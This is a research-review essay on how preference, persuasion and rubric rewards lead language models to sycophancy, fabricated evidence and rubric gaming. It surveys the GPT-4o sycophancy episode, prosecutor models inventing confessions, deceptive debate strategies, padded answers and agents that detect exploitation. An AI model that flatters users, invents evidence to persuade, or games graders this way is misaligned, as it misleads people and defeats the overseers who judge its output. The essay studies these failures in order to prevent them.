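Explanations that people liked helped them only a little. They did not help with AI-written posts, where readers were correct 44.9% of the time with an explanation and 45.4% with the post alone. One reason may be that when two explanations of an AI-written post disagreed about whether the author was AI or human, people chose the correct one just 50.8% of the time. People did prefer longer explanations, choosing one that was more than 50 words longer than the other 58.7% of the time.

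This result is milder than the one Wen and colleagues reported, since preference training did not make readers worse overall. The comparison is also imperfect, because the preference test compared the trained model with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier version. The result still shows that people can prefer an explanation without getting much use from it. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports a similar contrast for summaries, where training on automatic measures of factual accuracy improved accuracy more than training on human preferences did.

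The method that worked best used a second model to predict how likely a reader was to judge correctly after seeing an explanation. Calculating that reward required knowing who had written each post. For a question about free will, a developer could predict which conclusion an essay would lead readers to, but not whether they would be right to accept it, so rewarding the change of mind alone would train the model to persuade.

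### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product involved sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

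In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied heavily on approval. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

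The episode removes one doubt about the laboratory experiments, since nobody had designed this training to study failure. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of arguments, partly because a model can flatter someone without offering any argument. OpenAI also published no accuracy figures from before and after the update, described its explanation as an early assessment, and had changed several things at once.

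### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They assume that training finds the best possible model under a KL penalty. Training then multiplies the probability of each draft by e^(r/w), where r is the draft's reward and w is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the share of drafts that agree with the user beforehand,

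share that agree afterwards = p × A ÷ (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

where A is the average multiplier for drafts that agree and C is the average for drafts that correct the user. Agreement increases exactly when A is larger than C.

Suppose that A is 3 and C is 1. If 20% of drafts agreed before training, 43% will agree afterwards. If only 1% agreed before, 2.9% will agree afterwards, so a model that almost always corrects the mistake changes little. On a disputed philosophical question, a model's drafts may well fall on both sides, so training could shift more of them toward the user's view.

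Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Across all prompts, a model agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

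Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They did not test this, but it fits the GPT-4o episode, in which users rated replies to their own messages. Researchers could easily test it in philosophy by having one group of people ask about free will and state their own view, then comparing their ratings of the answers with those of people who did not write the questions.

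## What happens when persuasion is the reward?

The graders in those experiments were meant to reward good answers. Other researchers have rewarded persuasion directly, scoring a text only by how far it moves the grader's opinion. This is the extreme case, in which a sound argument scores no higher than an unsound one unless its soundness makes it more persuasive. It is worth studying even though a developer is unlikely to choose this reward for philosophy on purpose.

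### A prosecutor and a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to prosecute real cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose records run from 1674 to 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence, such as what a constable said under oath. The writer model, playing the prosecutor, sees this list. A second model, the juror, knows the charge but can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror replies and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

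final probability of guilt − starting probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn one starts at 0.1 and is instructed to demand overwhelming evidence. The prosecutor always argues for conviction, and it is prompted to be honest but not rewarded for honesty.

The fixed evidence makes fabrication measurable. Any witness, document, date or figure that appears in neither the list nor the description of the charge is an invention, whereas in an open-ended argument about taxes, an unfamiliar statistic might come from a source the checker doesn't know. Wei and colleagues had another model, the auditor, count these inventions, leaving out bad inferences and distortions of real evidence. Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 11 kinds of misconduct in 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. They might have agreed less often if they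 had judged the speeches before seeing the verdicts.

Before training, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by an average of 0.49. After 100 training steps, the average rise was 0.86, and the model's fabricated claims had gone from about one per game to more than six. The juror started at 0.1, so its final probability averaged 0.96 and must have been close to 1 in almost every test case, however weak the real evidence was. An 8-billion-parameter model also reached 0.86, after starting below 0.49. Both models also fabricated more when they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

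One case concerned a sailor's stolen bag of clothes. After the first speech, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the second speech, the prosecutor met both complaints by inventing a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, timed to the minute. Neither was on the list, and the Old Bailey records end decades before surveillance video existed.

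The juror and the auditor were the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It could pick out invented evidence when it had the evidence list, but as the juror it had no list and had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. So the juror failed mainly because it lacked information, much like the reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task, which had no access to the story. A grader with the same ability and better access to the evidence would have been much harder to fool.

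### Why the models fabricated

Some honest tactics were also linked to success. Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 31 legitimate and 11 illegitimate tactics, then tested which were associated with higher final probabilities across 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it, and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with higher probabilities, as was anchoring, which means opening with a piece of information that sets the reference point for what follows. These are correlations, so they don't prove that any one tactic changed the juror's mind.

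Training still amplified the dishonest tactics most, perhaps because they were easier to find, as Wei and colleagues suggest. The supply of material may also matter, since an honest prosecutor has used most of the good evidence by the third speech, while a dishonest one can always invent another witness.

The models may not always have known they were inventing things. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the model at each stage whether they were true. Later fabrications were easier to recognise, but on any given set of claims, the model made more mistakes the longer it had trained. It also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of prosecuting a case than when asked outside the game. The model may have been staying in role when it answered mid-prosecution, so this doesn't settle what it knew.

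### What reduced the misconduct

Instructions helped only until training began. When the prompt defined all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 illegitimate ones, the untrained 4B model used 6.2% fewer of the forbidden tactics and the 8B model 13.8% fewer. Fine-tuning on clean example speeches strengthened the effect, with reductions of up to 45.1%. Once reinforcement learning rewarded persuasion again, the models quickly went back to misconduct. In one game, the prosecutor's reasoning promised to avoid every forbidden tactic, and its speech then presented an invented letter as proof that the defendant had threatened the victim. (As quoted in the speech, the letter is a warning to the defendant.)

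Teaching the model to recognise fabrications didn't help much either. It became nearly perfect at spotting them but used almost as many illegitimate tactics as before.

A direct penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each illegitimate tactic the auditor found, kept the list of forbidden tactics in the prompt, and trained for 200 steps.

| Training with the penalty | Illegitimate tactics | Rise in juror's probability |
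|---|---|---|
| 4B, instructions only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8B, instructions only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4B, plus clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8B, plus clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty and the extra instructions reduced the 4B model's gain in persuasiveness, which had been about 76% without them. The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortions of the evidence. Because the auditor both set the penalty and measured the result, some of the measured drop in misconduct could reflect misconduct that the auditor missed. The human check offers some reassurance, since it included speeches from penalised models.

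In the stolen bag case, the penalised prosecutor argued from real evidence. A constable had found the clothes under a bed, and the defendants had lied about the room. After two speeches the juror was at 0.82, but neither speech mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into another room herself. Leaving out awkward evidence was not among the 11 illegitimate tactics.

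This kind of omission can mislead people too. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and no worse at debunking them. That is encouraging, but the model still increased belief in the conspiracies somewhat, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering.

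### Does it work on people?

Juror models are doubtful stand-ins for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments change minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotion.

Some of what a model learns from a simulated audience also works on people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on whichever of two sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts a simulated audience preferred. When people compared one model's sales pitches from before and after training, they chose the later version 56.2% of the time. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, often from a low base, and disinformation fell in the tenth. The share of one model's sales pitches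 that were misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in social media posts, which rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

The largest experiment on people, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, using a language model whose ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

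One of their methods is best-of-n sampling with predicted persuasion as the score. A reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion picked the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at each turn. For two open Llama models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made the claims 4.9 points more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion.

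Accuracy fell much more between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the training in ways it did not disclose, so this comparison can't show that training for persuasion caused the drop.

Much of the models' persuasiveness came from facts, or apparent facts. The most effective of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to present information and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experiment's conditions. However, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts.

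The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training produced 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages for the whole experiment were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive combination therefore produced nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average, but also about sixteen accurate claims, compared with about five.

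The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of the volume of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

It is still unclear how easily training can make a model more persuasive to people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested texts on ten political questions with 835 Americans. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03. Hackenburg and colleagues had found a benefit from learned preferences and none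 from fine-tuning. The experiments used different methods and formats, which may explain the conflict.

### When persuasion and truth went together

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that rewarding persuasion can be harmless or even useful. The researchers used reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. Two debaters read a story and argued for opposing answers, and a judge model that couldn't see the story chose between them.

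Reedi and colleagues changed the debaters' strategy prompts but not the models themselves. The prompts began as short instructions such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You lie". In each of 20 generations, the researchers discarded the weaker half of the prompts and had a model write variations on the rest. In one version of the experiment, they selected prompts for winning debates, whichever answer the debater defended. In the other, they selected pairs of prompts for helping the judge find the correct answer.

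The prompts selected for persuasion often matched or beat those selected for truth on new questions. They also had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The largest advantage, 13.94 percentage points, came from the smallest model with three training questions, where chance matters most. With 100 questions, the differences were about 3 points or less, and one favoured truth. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a strategy is accurate, because one that does equally badly on old and new questions has no gap.

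In one run, however, the deceptive strategies overtook the rational ones in the last two generations. Some of the surviving deceptive prompts instructed the debater to pose as the undisputed authority and stress an overwhelming consensus. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective.

This result doesn't contradict the trial experiment, because the settings differ in several ways.

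| | Old Bailey trials | Political conversations | Story debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None | Only the participant | Another debater with the story |
| What the judge could check | Almost nothing | Whatever they knew or looked up | The opponent's account of the story |
| Main measure of honesty or truth | Invented claims | Accuracy of claims | Whether the judge chose correctly |

A debater who invents a scene can be challenged by an opponent who has read the story, whereas the prosecutor who invents a confession faces no defence lawyer. Tricks can also cancel out when both debaters use them. Reedi and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy in debates where both sides used the same strategy, so the debater defending the right answer could boast of expertise too. They didn't count fabrications, so debaters could have invented more even as the judge chose correctly more often.

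Selection for persuasion did not use the answer key, so a developer could select essays about free will in the same way. Without an answer key for free will, though, the developer could not check whether the more persuasive essays were also closer to the truth.

### Possible counterparts in philosophy

None of these experiments used philosophical essays, so what follows is inference. Several of the tactics have obvious counterparts in such essays, although a grader would need different resources to catch each one.

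| Tactic in the experiments | Possible form in an essay | What a grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a document or witness | Citing a paper that doesn't exist | A search of the literature |
| Distorting testimony | Attributing a weaker argument to an opponent | The opponent's own text |
| Claiming a consensus | "Most philosophers now accept" an unpopular view | A survey of philosophers |
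| Omitting awkward evidence | Leaving out the best objection | Knowledge of the debate |
| Shifting the burden of proof | Treating a view as true until someone refutes it | A view on who bears the burden |

Invented citations should be the easiest to penalise, since a program can look them up. An accusation of shifting the burden of proof is much harder to check, because philosophers often disagree about where the burden lies.

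Rand's explanation may apply to reasons as well as facts. If a grader found an essay with ten arguments more convincing than one with three, training would favour essays with more arguments. Most philosophical positions don't have ten good arguments, so some of the extra ones could be weak. A fact-checker would still pass them if they contained no false statements of fact.

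## How do models score well on a rubric without writing well?

A bad essay can score well on a rubric in two ways, even though each criterion asks for something definite and so should be hard to meet with persuasive padding. The grader may credit a criterion that the essay doesn't meet, for example by accepting a confident tone as an answer to an objection. Or the essay may meet every criterion and still be bad because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately in their experiment on medical and scientific questions.

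### Credit that the answer has not earned

They trained their main writer model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two different graders. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the three-model reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong one, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both. The weak grader's mistakes were mostly lenient. In 19.8% of its science verdicts, it gave credit that the panel would have refused, and in only 4.4% it refused credit that the panel would have given.

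Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the false share of this new credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If a model gained credit for three criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejected the first, the rate would be 3/6, or 50%.

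| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the new credit was false by the panel's standard. The rise in false credit is better evidence of exploitation than its level, since a weak grader would give some false credit even if the writer model learned nothing. Larger writer models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same 25-point rise in medicine.

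Training with the weak grader still raised the medical model's HealthBench score, from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200. Later training undid only part of that gain, and the score was 27.7% at step 450. With the strong grader, the model reached 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit and used language models to sort them into three types. The last column below is an invented example that uses the criterion "states the strongest objection to compatibilism and answers it". Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely even if earlier events determine what they do. In this example, the rubric's author has in mind the objection that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so nobody controls what follows from them.

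| Mistake | Share of cases | An essay that wrongly gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | It states the objection clearly, then changes the subject |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | It says that compatibilism "survives the usual worries about control", and the grader fills in the rest |
| Taking a matching topic for the precise claim | 29.4% | It answers a different objection, that deliberation is pointless if the past has settled the outcome |

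The grading instructions already said to withhold credit unless an answer met every part of a criterion, so stricter wording may not help much. Splitting the criterion into one for stating the objection and one for answering it would probably help more. The second mistake may be harder to prevent in philosophy, where readers are supposed to interpret an argument charitably and supply steps the author took for granted.

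The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues think the similar proportions point to basic limits of rubric grading. They could also be similar because OpenAI made both graders.

Nearly empty sentences can earn credit from graders. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores given to bare assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications when the required content is missing. A philosophical equivalent might be "critics will of course object, and their concerns deserve to be taken seriously". *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that trained models produced answers containing claims to be correct or to have met the rubric. Their scores fell when a grader re-marked the answers with instructions not to reward such claims. At one late stage of training, all eight answers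 earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer favour the better answers to those prompts.

Strong graders are also sometimes too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of graders adding requirements of their own. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a safety filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter necessary.

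### What the rubric leaves out

A better grader helps less when the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained by the strong grader. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the answers without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

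| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and made more claims, including more false ones, but an answer that met more inclusion criteria did not have a higher proportion of false claims. Errors seem to have increased because the answers made more claims, much as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations.

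The comparison may overstate how much training worsened the model's answers. When judging without the rubric, the panel had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The trained model therefore lost partly because the panel was applying a different rubric. No doctors judged these pairs, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting. On HealthBench conversations, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

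But the pattern has appeared elsewhere. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training for clinical consultations raised coverage by 5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. Two model graders from different families also compared answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other preferred them in nearly all pairs. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubric scores into separate qualities and found that some fell steadily while the total rose.

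The clearest demonstration comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. The program's decision depends on ten features of the request, such as the tool and the user's role, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered in each case. One of their training rewards checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones.

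That reward reached 0.940, while the true quality of the cited reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. One late example cited eight features when three were enough. The explanations did not become unusually long, so a word limit would not have prevented this. When the reward also penalised irrelevant features, true quality rose to an average of 0.871. The reward that encouraged padding harmed quality in all ten replication runs, by varying amounts. Using a language model in the grader did no harm, but it only identified which features an explanation cited.

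A model could pad an essay on free will in the same way, by mentioning every consideration anyone has raised, which would be sure to include the ones that matter. Philosophy rubrics seem especially prone to this problem because soundness depends largely on avoiding false premises, missing steps and words that change their meaning. A rubric's author can list the objections an essay should discuss but can't list every mistake it might contain, and a catch-all criterion would leave the grader to find them.

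Some rubrics also give a lot of weight to things that language models do easily. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean rubric with 50 points for expression, 40 for content and 10 for organisation. An essay earns 10 of the expression points if fewer than 1% of its words have spelling errors.

### Catching it during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check called the self-internalization gap, which needs no second grader. It relies on a model scoring much higher on a rubric when the rubric is in its prompt. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model about 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak grader never raised the model's score without the rubric in the prompt above about 0.38.

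The answers written with the rubric therefore serve as a target. The model writes ten of them for each test prompt, and the researchers calculate how likely the same model would be to write each token with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. A gap of −0.3, for example, means that removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely.

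In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The weak grader's own score kept rising until about the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. A developer could use the gap instead, without paying for a panel.

However, the check measures progress toward meeting the rubric, which may not improve the writing. With the strong grader in medicine, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. The check also works only if the model can write well once it sees the criteria. If a model can't tell which objection to compatibilism is strongest, telling it to answer the strongest one won't produce a useful target.

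Wang and colleagues planted a flaw in the grading themselves, adding 0.5 to a model grader's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout). They also kept the score without the bonus, so they could see when the 4-billion-parameter model writing the answers began to include the feature to the detriment of the task. This happened in six of the eight combinations of feature and task they tried.

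Models began exploiting a feature anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They tended to start early when the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and late when it was more common in bad answers, as self-praise was. Models took at least 460 steps to start exploiting self-praise on both tasks. In philosophy, models might therefore exploit a habit that good essays share, such as numbering the premises, sooner than an obvious trick.

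Other graders did not always detect the damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares pairs of answers, the model trained with the self-praise bonus on the other task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for its counterpart trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the exploits happened to suit the test's grader.

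They then built an agent that searches training logs for the point where the exploitation starts. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but no information about the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes what has changed, measures how common the change is, and narrows down when it began. The best version detected the exploitation in all six runs and missed the reference starting point by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected it in all six but located the start less accurately. Simpler monitors, which judged samples from 16 points in training one point at a time, missed it in three of the six runs, even with access to the scores.

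Every run in this comparison contained an exploit, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features also left traces in the wording or layout, and Wang and colleagues caution that subtler changes in meaning may need stronger evaluators or human reviewers. An agent like this could probably detect that a model's essays no longer included concessions to the other side, but someone would still have to judge whether that mattered.

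### Rubrics that models write

A training run may need a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts, so developers often have a language model write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward honesty when the evidence can't support the answer a question demands. In one task, the documents reported no trials testing whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, but the question required a single probability. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, as if the absence of trials showed that the drug had no effect. Another model, writing to exploit the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents didn't support any probability, scored 36.

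The benchmark repeats this procedure across many tasks. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest score it can, and a second model scores that answer alongside an honest one. A third model then checks the attacker's answer against a prepared list of what the evidence does and doesn't permit. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer breaks those limits and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

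Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, they failed on 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the prepared lists never failed on those 45, but the same lists also determined what counted as a violation, so the test favoured them. A crude rubric that only required a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better with rubrics tailored to each task. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can show an attacker what to claim.

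Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped, but not enough. Failure rates on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for a version of GPT-5.6, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

On the 150 tasks, rubrics from three Claude models failed on 52–60% of those with too little evidence, and on none of those whose question rested on a premise that the documents contradicted. Philosophy is closer to the tasks with too little evidence. If someone asks for a yes-or-no answer about free will, the rubric may award points for a firm verdict, and an essay that finds the arguments inconclusive would lose those points. The prepared list would also be harder to write for such an essay, because philosophers disagree about which arguments are conclusive.

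The failure rates depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, three checkers produced rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The attacker sees the rubric and tries to beat it, whereas a writer model in training usually learns about the rubric only through its scores.

Qin and colleagues ran a smaller test without an attacker, in which a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks. In 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the answer with the highest rubric score was honest in all 13. The other five tasks produced no honest answers. This is encouraging for using rubrics to choose among a few drafts, but less so for training a model on them. Methods such as Rubric Dropout and *RubricArmor* (2026) aim to make rubric rewards harder to exploit.

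### When the checklist beats the expert

The experiment closest to philosophical writing used academic papers, mostly from computer science. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section from a good paper, such as the abstract or the introduction, and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both the writers and the graders. When a grader chose the better of the two sections without a rubric, it preferred the model's text to the expert's original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When it used rubrics that a model had written for each section, it preferred the model's text every time.

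The rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", a section that restates material from the whole paper, and took points off the expert's version for details the expert had left out on purpose. The sections were about equally long, so a preference for length can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections outscored the models'. In each round, they gave a language model the cases where the expert had lost, warned it not to rely on superficial signs of human authorship, and had it revise the instructions. On papers not used in the revisions, the average score for the experts' sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the average for the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded choosing what to include, writing concisely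 and keeping to the section's purpose.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that the new rubrics measure quality rather than just detect human prose. All of the papers had human authors, but the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones.

Training on the tuned rubrics also seems to have improved the writing. In a blind comparison on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained version of Qwen3.5-27B to the original by 16 to 2. They said the original often wrote mini-papers and included needless detail. The study was small, and the researchers were judging a method they had designed.

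The model could exploit even the tuned rubrics. After the first round of training, it scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, where the expert's text counts as 10. On a second set, which Li and colleagues tuned to catch its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. Another round that included the second set raised that score back to 10.4. The results also depended on the grader. Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest grader they tested, still ranked model text above expert text for stories and Wikipedia articles when it used tuned rubrics.

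A developer could tune rubrics on published philosophy in the same way, and those rubrics might well give a higher score to an essay that develops one objection properly than to one that lists nine. It is less clear whether they would favour sound arguments. Skilled philosophers publish on both sides of the free-will debate, so rubrics tuned to reward their work would have to give high scores to arguments for incompatible conclusions. The models in this experiment were also given the rest of the paper, so they only had to present an argument that someone else had already made.

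## Can model graders tell sound philosophical arguments from plausible ones?

Even a well-tuned rubric needs a grader that can recognise when an argument fails. On average, the best models now agree fairly well with experts about which philosophical arguments are good. But model graders have given high marks to worthless arguments that closely resemble good ones, and training can make such mistakes common even if they were rare at first.

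### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected critiques of philosophical texts and rated them by hand. One of the texts attacks a principle usually credited to Hume, that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that merely describe how things are. Its argument, with names from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, is roughly this:

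1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like plain descriptions, one of a woman's belief and one of her reliability.

One critique, that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought", is mistaken. Premise 1 reports a moral belief without endorsing it, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

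A better critique attacks premise 2, because that premise introduces the "ought". If Aunt Dahlia has beliefs about what people ought to do, and all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do those things. So someone who accepts premise 1 but denies that there are moral obligations can't accept premise 2.

Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1. The table also shows how Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the first critique.

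| Quality | Critique of premise 1, experts | Critique of premise 1, Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The experts rated the two critiques equally clear and relevant. The bad one scored lower only on correctness and strength, the two qualities Opus 4 misjudged. Opus 4 noticed that premise 1 describes a belief, but decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", which it called a well-known fallacy. Hiding a moral claim in a premise is a common fault in arguments of this kind, and this argument does have it, but in the other premise.

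The error was one of Opus 4's largest on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical kind of mistake because the model reached the wrong verdict without thinking much. Showing models examples first could make them reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures but not all.

### How the experts rated critiques

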